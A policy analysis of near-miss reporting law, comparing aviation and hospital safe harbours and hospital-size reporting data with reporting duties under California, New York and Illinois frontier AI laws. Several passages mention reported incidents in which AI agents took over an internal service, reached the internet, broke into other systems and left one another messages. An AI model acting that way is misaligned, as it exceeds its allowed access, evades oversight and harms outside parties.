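The figures can't show what share of near misses hospitals reported, or how many they would have reported without the legal protection. Pennsylvania has no comparable count from before the law. The trend is also unclear, since total reports rose in 2025 but the hospitals' preliminary reporting rate fell from 32.5 to 32.0 per 1,000 patient-days. Kepner and Jones warn that such changes may reflect differences in reporting rather than in safety.

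### Denmark's patient safety law

Denmark extended the approach of its aviation law to hospitals in 2004. The Danish Patient Safety Act requires health staff to report adverse events and near misses to a national database. Employers, health authorities and courts may not punish someone for reporting.

This protection does not stop the authorities from investigating a patient's complaint about the same error and acting on what they find. The American aviation waiver covers that situation, because the FAA gives up the penalty however it learned of the violation. A Danish nurse who expects a complaint therefore gets less protection from reporting than an American pilot does. The difference hardly matters for a near miss that no patient noticed.

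Denmark had no comparable national count before 2004, so its hospitals can't be used to test the effect of immunity either. Staff still had some reason to feel accused despite the ban on punishment, because some Danish health services went on treating incidents mainly as the failings of individuals.

### The case against protection

Bond told pilots in 1979 that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and Bond said that immunity had blocked another 116. If so, the waiver stopped about a quarter of the cases:

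116 ÷ (324 + 116) = 0.26

Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed this. He said that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed, and that another 40% involved faulty FAA equipment or procedures. If those shares apply to all 116 cases, immunity alone blocked about 37, which is still a real drawback. Pilots' representatives admitted that some people abused the waiver but argued that none of the abuses had involved an accident or an injury.

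Protection can also take evidence away from victims. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents first used an internal service to reach the internet, a near miss that did not harm Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported it under a full privilege and Hugging Face had later sued over the July breach, Hugging Face could not have used the report to prove that OpenAI already knew of the danger. A near-miss report that concerns no victim when a company files it may therefore be the most important document in a later victim's case.

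The usual reply is to protect the report but not the facts. A court could still obtain the agents' messages and the activity logs, and question the engineers about what they remember. This works fairly well in hospitals, where patients can ask for their own medical records, but less well for AI, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and an outsider may not know what to ask for. The law would need to require developers to preserve the logs. It could also require them to keep a simple register, outside the privilege, giving the date of each near miss and the system involved. A victim's lawyer could then see that something had happened and ask for the original records.

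Supporters of protection also argue that victims lose nothing, since the company would never have written the report without it. That is a good argument if protection produces reports. The Danish figures give some evidence that secrecy does. The evidence that immunity does is thin, and none of these systems provides a before-and-after count for privilege.

Confidentiality also keeps useful information from the public. The people who run a confidential system may know which airline or hospital has the most near misses but be unable to tell its passengers or patients. NASA reduces this problem by putting reports without names in a public database, which people have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to tell the patient about a serious event in writing within seven days, so an injured patient learns of the injury despite the law's secrecy. A similar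 duty would suit AI developers whose agents enter someone else's system, whether or not the agents do any damage.

### What protects AI developers now

California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, and New York has a similar exemption, so a rival can't use a records request to read what a developer told the state. This addresses the disclosure problem that halved the number of aviation reports in Denmark.

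But a public-records exemption is only one of the four protections. It doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy, and it doesn't guarantee a lighter penalty. California officials may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names. If it receives only two or three reports, it may be unable to tell the public much about them without revealing who filed them.

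California's law also forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report concerns. To be protected, employees must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team who reports agents leaving one another messages may not meet either condition, because the engineer's job may fall outside the definition and most near misses are neither violations of the law nor obvious signs of catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees but also depends on a suspected violation.

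The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a federal law on cyberattacks, combines these protections. It exempts the reports it requires from public-records requests and bars regulators from bringing a case based solely on such a report. It also keeps the report, and any document created only to prepare it, out of court, but leaves every other record available to plaintiffs. The Act covers substantial incidents at companies such as power suppliers and banks, not near misses by AI developers, but the drafter of a near-miss reporting law could borrow most of it.

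### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

In 2023 Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, using aviation as a guide. At the time, incident databases relied mostly on press reports, and journalists seldom hear about events that harm nobody. Shrishak wanted incentives for the companies that use AI systems as well as for those that build them.

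The safe-harbour pilots that GovAI recommends have a similar aim. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, also proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part. It would combine this with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they participate in good faith.

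The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop of a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, with no blanket safe harbour for developers. That position is compatible with a safe harbour for near misses, provided it doesn't cover severe harms.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. AI incidents also occur in many sectors, each with its own regulators. A close relationship between regulator and industry, which has helped aviation, could let AI companies capture the regulator.

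NASA's system mainly protects individuals, while the AI proposals mainly protect companies. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations, and it expects them to stop the violation at once and fix its cause. This programme is the closer model for an AI developer. Unlike a pilot, who usually can't redesign the cockpit, a developer can change its own test environment, and it should have to do so in exchange for leniency.

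The aviation conditions would also need rewriting:

- **Inadvertent violations.** An agent may pursue a break-in with great persistence although nobody at the company intended it. The rule should ask what the company meant to do, not what the agent was trying to achieve.
- **No crimes.** Entering a computer system without permission can be a crime. If the exclusion covered everything that would be criminal had a person done it, companies would lose protection for many of the near misses that regulators most want to hear about.
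- **Ten days to report.** Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, so the period has to run from discovery. The words "should have known" would still matter. Counting from the monitor's alert on 27 June, not from the discovery of the takeover on 4 July, OpenAI would have had until 7 July.
- **No violation in the past five years.** A pilot may go a whole career without needing the waiver twice. A company running millions of agent tasks might use it up in a week. A limit of one waiver for each underlying fault would make more sense, since it would give the company a reason to fix the fault before it recurs.

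### Why protection matters more to a small developer

Suppose that reporting a near miss carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $4 million to fight and settle. The expected cost is the same for any company:

0.05 × $4 million = $200,000

A company with billions in revenue can treat the risk of such a lawsuit as a routine expense. For a team of ten with $3 million in the bank, it is a 5% chance of going out of business. The team can't spread that risk over hundreds of reports, and it may have no lawyer to explain which protections apply. Its founder could reasonably keep quiet even when the average cost of reporting is small. Privilege would help such a company more than immunity from a fine, because the lawsuit could close it.

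The same lack of money makes the protection more tempting to misuse. Suppose the team's agent has a fault that could cause $20 million in damage. The team could pay at most $3 million of that, so the threat of a lawsuit already gives it too little reason to be careful. If reporting the fault also let it escape the regulator's penalty, the team might find it cheaper to report the fault every month than to fix it. A large developer has more to lose, including customers and staff who would notice a pattern.

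A regulator is also less likely to detect a near miss that a small company doesn't report. The FAA can act on what controllers, passengers and other crews have seen. When a ten-person company's AI agent nearly causes harm, the only independent evidence may be a customer's log, if the customer kept one.

A regulator could give small developers generous protection for the first report of a fault and much less for the second. It could waive the fine if the company reports within ten days of discovery, preserves its logs, tells anyone whose systems the agent entered and fixes the fault by an agreed date. The report would not be admissible in court. If the same fault recurred after the agreed date, the waiver would no longer apply, and a plaintiff could use the first report to show that the company had known about the fault.

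## What hospital size does to reporting

A small developer might report a smaller share of its near misses than a large one because it has fewer specialists, or a larger share because its staff know and trust one another. Hospitals offer some evidence, since they range from rural ones with six beds to centres with more than 500, and researchers in several countries have compared how their staff report. The results seem to conflict, because staff in small hospitals often describe a better climate for admitting mistakes, yet in some countries fewer of them file reports.

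### The American safety culture survey

The largest of these comparisons uses a questionnaire from the federal research agency AHRQ. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture™ (SOPS®) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Hare, Tapia and colleagues, 2022) combines answers from about 206,000 staff at 400 hospitals and divides the hospitals by size into eight groups, three of which are shown below.

| Average share of staff | 6–24 beds | 100–199 beds | 500 or more beds |
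|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers, average of ten topics | 74% | 68% | 66% |
| Favourable answers on response to error | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| Disagree that staff's mistakes are held against them | 67% | 59% | 57% |
| Agree that their unit has enough staff | 52% | 42% | 37% |
| Think staff always or mostly report mistakes caught before reaching the patient | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Reported at least one event in the past year | 42% | 45% | 48% |

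The response-to-error score combines answers to four questions about whether a unit learns from mistakes, blames people for them and supports the staff involved.

The smallest hospitals did at least as well as every other group on all ten topics, but they had the smallest share of staff who had reported anything, at 42%. That share doesn't rise steadily with size. It is between 45% and 47% in all six middle groups and 48% in the largest hospitals.

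Two similar questions in the table measure different things. The first is how often staff report mistakes that somebody caught, which is close to the share of near misses reported. Hospital size makes almost no difference to this measure. The second is whether a person filed any report in the past year. That depends on how many events the person encounters as well as on their willingness to report, so a nurse who saw nothing go wrong all year counts as a non-reporter.

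The same pattern appears when hospitals or their staff are grouped by something other than size. Staff who don't deal directly with patients gave more favourable answers than those who do (75% against 68%), and fewer of them had reported an event (33% against 49%). Telemetry units, which monitor patients' hearts continuously, had the lowest culture score of any kind of unit and the largest share of staff who had reported an event. Among regions, the group of southern states around Tennessee had the best culture score and the smallest share of staff who had reported one. The most likely explanation is that people who see more go wrong report more and think less of their hospital's safety. Managers are an exception, because of all staff groups they had both the best opinion of their hospitals and the largest share who had reported an event, perhaps because they hear about other people's events.

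These are all averages of what staff said about themselves and their colleagues, and nobody checked them against actual reports. Hospitals submit the data voluntarily, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* describes the data as not representative of all American hospitals. The 2022 edition includes 400 hospitals, fewer than 7% of the total.

### Why few small hospitals report a death

Japan is a clearer case of the same problem. Since 2015, Japanese hospitals have had to tell a national centre about any unexpected death that treatment may have caused, although the law sets no explicit penalty for failing to. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (Fujita, Seto and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 survey of 3,215 hospitals, of which 603 (18.8%) replied. Among those that replied, 29.4% of hospitals with 200 beds or more had reported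 at least one such death in the previous two years, compared with 6.4% of smaller hospitals.

It would be easy to conclude that small hospitals hide deaths. But a hospital with more patients has more deaths that it could report, and the percentages don't allow for that. The Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of rare and independent events, can convert them into expected numbers of reports. If a hospital's expected number is λ, then:

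chance of at least one report = 1 − e^(−λ)

and so λ = −ln(1 − share of hospitals with at least one report)

Larger hospitals: −ln(1 − 0.294) = 0.35

Smaller hospitals: −ln(1 − 0.064) = 0.07

On average, a larger hospital filed 5.3 times as many death reports as a smaller one, calculated from the unrounded numbers. Much of that difference could come from the number of beds alone. Fujita and colleagues don't give the average size of each group, but if the larger hospitals averaged 400 beds and the smaller ones 100, beds would account for a factor of 4, leaving a factor of 1.3. If the averages were 300 and 100, a factor of 1.8 would be left.

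Larger hospitals also treat more dangerous conditions. Among hospitals with a critical care centre, 45.1% had reported a death, compared with 14.4% of the rest. Differences in patients could therefore explain much of the remaining difference in reporting, even if large and small hospitals are equally honest. The model treats all hospitals in a group as alike, which they are not, so both expected numbers are probably somewhat too low.

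Fujita and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression that adjusted for the type of hospital, critical care and a long list of safety practices. After adjustment, the odds of having reported a death were still 2.2 times as high for hospitals with 200 to 399 beds as for those with fewer than 200. For hospitals with 400 beds or more, the odds were only 1.5 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If small size itself discouraged reporting, one would expect the largest hospitals to differ most from the smallest.

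Hospitals where the person in charge of patient safety looks for problems in staff's reports of complications had twice the odds of having reported a death. A hospital of any size can have a second person read these reports, and that person may catch deaths that a doctor took for ordinary complications. Federal inspectors found the same failure of recognition in American hospitals.

A regulator can learn little from one small hospital filing no reports. At an expected 0.07 reports in two years, a small hospital files about one every 30 years. A hospital has a 5% chance of filing nothing when its expected number is 3, so a small hospital would have to go about 90 years without a report before the absence became suspicious. A regulator can learn much more from a group. Ninety such hospitals should file about three reports between them in a single year, and if they filed none, the regulator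 would have reason to ask why.

The same model makes the American result less puzzling. If 42% of staff in the smallest hospitals and 48% in the largest had filed at least one report, the expected number of reports per person is 0.54 in the smallest and 0.65 in the largest. Staff in the largest hospitals would need to encounter only about 20% more reportable events each to account for the whole difference.

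### Reports per bed, per admission and per person

Fujita and colleagues calculated reports per bed for ordinary incidents and near misses, which Japanese staff report voluntarily within their own hospital. Hospitals with 200 beds or more received 4.40 reports per bed in a year, and smaller ones received 3.61. This gap disappeared in the regression. Hospitals with 200 to 399 beds received an estimated 0.10 fewer reports per bed than the smallest group, and those with 400 or more received an estimated 0.03 more.

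The remaining differences mostly had to do with how hospitals handled reports. Hospitals that used root cause analysis, in which a team traces an event to the conditions that allowed it, received 1.33 more reports per bed than those with no particular method. Hospitals whose safety managers followed up patients' complaints and questions received 1.19 more, and those that turned reports into manuals or case studies received 0.70 more. Fujita and colleagues think staff report more when they can see that somebody uses their reports. That fits the survey of Chinese operating-room nurses, in which those who received feedback were more likely to have reported.

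The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a hospital that receives many reports has more reason to adopt a formal method of analysis. Hospitals with good reporting systems may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, which fewer than one in five did. The regression also doesn't prove that size makes no difference. For hospitals with 200 to 399 beds, the margin of error runs from about 0.8 fewer reports per bed to 0.6 more, which includes the original gap of 0.5 between them and the smallest hospitals.

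Even if the gap did disappear, size could still matter indirectly, because a large hospital may find it easier to spare people for root cause analysis. But a small hospital that found a way to do the same analysis should then receive about as many reports per bed, so small hospitals would not be bound to report less.

Beds are also an imperfect measure of activity, since a bed in a busy acute hospital holds more patients in a year than one in a hospital for long stays. Suppose that each bed takes 20 patients a year in the smaller hospitals and 30 in the larger ones. These numbers are invented, but they change the result:

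Smaller hospitals: 3.61 ÷ 20 = 0.18, or 18 reports per 100 admissions

Larger hospitals: 4.40 ÷ 30 = 0.15, or 15 reports per 100 admissions

The larger hospitals report more per bed but less per admission. The choice of activity measure can therefore change which organisation looks more candid when comparing organisations of different sizes.

Howell and colleagues found no clear link between size and reporting rate when they compared 2011 reports from 148 English hospital trusts, the NHS bodies that run one or more hospitals. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The correlation between a trust's number of beds and its reporting rate was −0.07 (p = 0.43). If there were no link, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance 43% of the time. Neither the number of nurses per bed nor being a teaching hospital had a clear link with the rate either.

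Staff's opinions of their trust correlated slightly more strongly with reporting rates. Rates were higher where staff thought the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on changes (0.20), and lower where they thought it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates between trusts (0.26² ≈ 0.07).

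The English result is good evidence that size matters little among organisations that are already large. It is much weaker evidence about small ones, because Howell and colleagues left out specialist hospitals and organisations without inpatient beds.

The paper is also unreliable on how litigation relates to reporting. Its text describes the link between litigation claims and reported harm as negative, but its table gives a positive coefficient of 9.30 (confidence interval 2.04 to 16.54), which means that trusts with more claims per bed reported more harm. When harmless incidents were included, claims had no clear link with the reporting rate. The conclusion that hospitals with more reports face fewer claims therefore lacks support, and it is not a sound basis for assuring a company that disclosure will keep it out of court.

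### A strong correlation from five numbers

In Saudi Arabia, the relationship between hospital size and reporting appears to be the reverse of the American one. *Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* (Alkahf and Alonazi, 2024) analysed a national survey of 145,657 staff at 392 hospitals that used the same AHRQ questionnaire. Larger hospitals scored worse on response to error (correlation with bed capacity −0.92), as in the United States, but they also had a smaller share of staff who had reported an event in the past year (−0.91).

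Those figures are far less conclusive than they look. Alkahf and Alonazi sorted the hospitals into five size groups, averaged each group and calculated the correlations from the five averages. Each correlation is therefore based on five data points, not on 392 hospitals or 145,657 people. With so few points, the margin of error around −0.91 runs from about −0.15 to −0.99.

Averaging also removes the differences between hospitals of similar size, which may be much larger than the differences between groups. And a correlation measures how closely points fit a line, regardless of how steep the line is. On the American question about caught mistakes, the share of staff who thought colleagues usually reported such mistakes was 66%, 66%, 66%, 66%, 65%, 64%, 65% and 64% across the eight size groups. If the groups are numbered from 1 to 8, the correlation with size is −0.86, although the shares differ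 by at most two percentage points. Alkahf and Alonazi themselves describe the differences in reporting frequency between size groups as minor.

Comparisons of a few hospitals don't settle whether reporting rises or falls with hospital size. In *Culture of Blame*, 7% of staff at a county general hospital had reported an event, compared with 29% at a clinical hospital centre. Yet 34% of the county hospital's staff rated its safety as excellent, about twice the share at the clinical centre. This is a more extreme version of the American pattern.

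*Assessment of patient safety culture among healthcare employees* compared five public hospitals in Eswatini and found that the main referral hospital, which treats the most patients, had the lowest share of staff who had reported an event, at 24.3%. Smaller hospitals there also gave themselves better safety grades. Exposure to more events evidently doesn't guarantee more reports, since a hospital can be so busy, or so harsh on mistakes, that staff leave many of them unreported.

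*Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh* compared a large facility with a small one. Staff at the small facility rated management support, open communication and freedom from punishment higher, but the two sites did not differ clearly in how often staff said they reported events.

Staff in small hospitals fairly consistently describe a better climate in these surveys, but the results conflict on whether they file more reports or fewer. A good climate may help, but it is clearly not enough to make people report.

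### The smallest hospitals and general practices

American critical access hospitals are a closer match for small AI developers. They are mostly rural, have no more than 25 inpatient beds and offer limited services. *Adverse Event Reporting Practices by U.S. Hospitals* (Farley, Haviland and colleagues, 2010) surveyed risk managers, who usually run incident reporting, at 952 hospitals in 2009. The response rate was 79%, far higher than in Japan.

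Critical access hospitals, which are very small, were about as likely as other hospitals to have a central reporting system (98.5% versus 97.6%), but their systems were simpler. In 2009, 30.8% of critical access hospitals with a reporting system kept it entirely on paper, compared with 12.1% of other hospitals.

The small hospitals seemed at least as careful with reporters' names. When a reporter was identified, 69.6% of critical access hospitals always kept the name private, compared with 58.3% of other hospitals. The difference was no longer clear after adjustment for ownership, location and other characteristics. About 54% of both groups always allowed anonymous reports, though anonymity may do little to hide a reporter's identity among the small staff of a 25-bed hospital.

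Doctors in critical access hospitals appeared to report less. After adjustment, the odds that a risk manager received at least some reports from doctors were 55% lower in these hospitals than in others. Very small hospitals have few doctors, and each may work closely with the nurse who fills in the form. Paper forms alone are unlikely to have put doctors off, because hospitals with entirely computerised systems also had lower odds of receiving doctors' reports.

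Farley and colleagues urge caution about their data. Of the hospitals whose risk managers described a computer-only system in 2005, 37% described one that used paper in 2009. Some hospitals may have gone back to paper, but a new risk manager may also have understood the question differently. The survey is also old. It asked about policies and who reports but didn't count reports, so it can't show whether critical access hospitals captured a larger or smaller share of their near misses.

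General practices are smaller still. Howell and colleagues note that English primary care centres rarely report incidents, which is one reason their study excluded these centres. This is the least encouraging evidence about small organisations, but they give no count. Most general practice patients are also less ill than hospital patients and go home after a short visit, so staff may never learn that something went wrong. Without an independent search for errors, nobody can tell how much of the low reporting rate is due to fewer incidents rather than less reporting of them.

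### What carries over to AI developers

No hospital in these studies is as small as a team of a dozen. Even in the group of smallest American hospitals, an average of 131 people per hospital answered the survey. The hospital evidence is therefore more useful for identifying the factors that size reflects than for predicting how often a very small AI company will report. In hospitals, those factors seem to be exposure to events, staff time, the way an organisation analyses reports, and closeness among colleagues.

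Exposure matters as much for AI developers as for hospitals, but headcount and revenue are poor measures of it. In a hospital, the numbers of beds, patients and staff rise together because every patient needs nursing. An AI developer can add a million agent tasks without hiring anyone. If an agent has one serious near miss in every million tasks, a team of ten whose agents complete 50,000 tasks a week should expect 2.6 near misses a year, while a team of the same size whose agents complete 2,000 tasks a week should expect about 0.1.

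If both teams noticed and reported everything, the busier one would have a 7% chance of a year without a report, and the quieter one about a 90% chance. A regulator who knew only that both companies employ ten people could not tell whether a year without reports was suspicious. It would also need to know how many tasks their agents perform.

The number of tasks is still only a rough measure. An agent that can move money or change a customer's database poses more risk per task than one that summarises documents, just as a critical care bed carries more risk than one for recovery from minor surgery. It would therefore be sensible to count tasks separately for agents that can act on outside systems. The Japanese death reports also suggest judging the developers that report least as a group, since a hundred of them together can provide a meaningful count even though each files too few reports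 to be judged alone.

The hospital findings on staff time apply only partly to AI developers. Staff at small American hospitals were more likely than those at large ones to think their unit had enough people, but a ten-person start-up with a product deadline probably lacks that advantage. The shortage of specialists is a better parallel. In Japan, hospitals with a dedicated safety manager received 4.39 reports per bed and those without one received 2.92, although most of that difference disappeared after adjustment for what hospitals did with the reports. A small developer that can't afford a safety manager might therefore get most of the benefit by giving an existing engineer a fixed hour each week to follow up on reports.

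The way an organisation analyses reports is the most useful of the four for a small developer because it is the easiest to change. A team of ten can trace one near miss a month to its causes, often by replaying the agent's log, and record what it changed as a result. It can also treat customers' complaints as possible near misses, as the Japanese hospitals with more reports did. The evidence that these habits increase reporting is only correlational, but they take little effort and would help the developer fix faults even if reporting did not increase.

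Closeness among colleagues may carry over to start-ups, but its value for reporting is doubtful. Small American hospitals had a better climate than the largest ones on almost every measure, yet their staff gave only slightly higher estimates of how often colleagues reported caught mistakes. Colleagues who work side by side may fix a problem on the spot and never write it down. Even a founder who hears about every near miss in conversation still has to make sure somebody files a report, because otherwise the customer, the publisher of the model and other companies with the same fault would not learn of it.

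## Which developers present AI laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act base reporting duties on the computing power a developer used to train its model. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union does much the same with a lower threshold. None of the main AI laws uses a count of agent tasks, though one would help a regulator judge how many near misses to expect from a developer. These laws leave out most near misses, but a legislature that wanted to add them would probably start from the same coverage rules.

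### Computing power decides who must report

In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. A start-up with no customers has the same duty to report as OpenAI if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty doesn't cover a company that has never trained such a model, even if it has $50 billion in revenue and runs millions of agents on other companies' models.

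California requires all frontier developers, not only large ones, to report incidents within 15 days, but people often miss this. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the duty on "a frontier developer", and the National Law Review reads it that way too. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, wrote that the duty falls on *large* frontier developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the rule correctly in the article, but its title suggests that only the largest companies have to report. The mistake is easy to make because most of the other duties, and all of the fines for not reporting, apply only to large frontier developers.

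| Law | Who must report | What size changes | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million in revenue: published safety framework, regular risk summaries | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only |
| New York | The same, except for academic research at the state's universities | As in California, plus registration and a share of the office's costs | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large frontier developers only |
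| Illinois | Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Simpler compliance for small firms under the code of practice | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider of any size |

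The three states also require developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must report it to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office named in the table.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in starting point as well as length. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on incidents, counts the 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The section has no rule for which applies if the two come on different days. Suppose a company learns the facts on 1 March and its lawyers conclude on 20 March that the event was reportable. It could argue that its report was due on 23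 March instead of 4 March. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prevents that argument by counting only from reasonable belief.

The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which the company discovered on 4 July 2026, shows why the length of a reporting deadline can matter. If the state laws had covered it, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet by another route. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so a report on the last day would have come too late to help prevent the attack. An earlier report might not have prevented it either.

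A short deadline need not be a heavy burden for a small team. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, through their reporting forms, whether the developer was using the model internally. All three states let the developer amend the report later. Deciding within three days whether an event meets the definition is harder, especially for a company without a lawyer.

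### What $500 million in revenue adds

A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must write and publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, it must also summarize for the state its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. California and Illinois require it to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements begin in 2028, a year after the duty to report incidents.

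The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company may also use it to promise to report near misses. Each state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Such a promise would therefore be enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason not to make it.

The revenue threshold counts sales of any kind, including those of affiliates. A ten-person laboratory controlled by a large retailer is therefore a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing is small under these laws, although it can easily afford a safety team. California's law says the category is meant for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where companies can spend heavily for years before they sell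 much.

### A duty without a fine

California, Illinois and New York can fine only large frontier developers for failing to report incidents. California's penalty clause, as codified in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to these developers. So do the clauses in the Illinois law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that amended New York's original law. A small frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but these statutes set no fine for doing so.

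The duty still has some effect. In California and Illinois, failing to report is a violation, and the developer's safety staff can disclose it to the Attorney General and are protected from retaliation if they do. This gives an engineer at a small frontier developer some leverage over a founder who does not want to report.

The missing fine may matter less than it seems, because the states have few ways of discovering a small frontier developer's incidents and may not know that the company exists. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but neither requires small ones to register. California has no registration. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but the report need not state the computing power used to train the model, only details such as the model's languages and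 intended uses. A small company that has trained a frontier model but not yet released it does not have to publish anything.

New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. A state office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

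California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a large company. It is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. The EU could fine the same company 3% of its revenue, or $300 million.

### Fine-tuned and unfinished models

Most small developers start from somebody else's model, and whether they must report may depend on how the law defines a frontier developer. California and New York define one as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A team that downloads a model already above the threshold and trains it for another week has itself used only a tiny fraction of that computing power, so on the natural reading it isn't a frontier developer.

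Illinois left those words out. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications count both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a lawyer could argue that the same team is a frontier developer in Illinois and has 72 hours to report. The legislature probably didn't intend to cover every company that adapts a very large open-weight model, but a small developer can't be sure until the state issues guidance or a court decides.

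A company that only runs another company's model, without training it further, has no duty to report in any of the three states.

The laws also leave a gap during training. They cover a developer once it starts a training run meant to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but it only has to report incidents that involve a frontier model, defined as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If agents running on a half-trained model escape from a test, the developer can argue that the model wasn't yet a frontier model. This gap matters in practice because some of OpenAI's earliest warnings came from agents in training runs.

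Companies below the threshold can report voluntarily, but with weaker guarantees of review and confidentiality. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from frontier developers. The state must review frontier developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others. The exemption from public-records requests covers reports of a "critical safety incident", which by definition involves a frontier model. A ten-person company that reported a near miss by a smaller model therefore couldn't be certain that the state could keep the report secret.

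### What 10²⁶ operations cost

The price of crossing the threshold depends on how many useful operations a chip performs each second and on what it costs to rent:

**cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Nvidia rates its H100, a chip that many developers have used for training since 2023, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. At $2 an hour:

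10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 69 million chip-hours

69.4 million × $2 = $139 million

With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days.

Nvidia's newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and faster still in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. It also costs more to rent. Rental prices vary widely with demand and contract length, so the prices below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer changes. The last row is a hypothetical chip twice as fast as the B200.

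| Chip and arithmetic | Useful operations per second | Price per hour | Chip-hours | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $2 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $3 | 69 million | $208 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | $4 | 31 million | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | $4 | 15 million | $62 million |
| Invented future chip, 8-bit | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | $5 | 8 million | $39 million |

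A faster chip lowers the cost only if its rental price rises proportionally less than its speed. In these examples, switching to 8-bit arithmetic affects the cost more than switching chips. The laws count "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so a cheaper 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that moves to 8-bit training could cross the threshold for about half the money.

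These figures cover only the computing for the model itself. Salaries, data and abandoned experiments would add considerably to the cost of a real project.

Very small companies are far below the threshold. A team with $3 million could buy about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the prices in the first row, or 2% of the amount needed. For now, a small frontier developer is a company with rich backers and modest sales, and there can't be many such companies.

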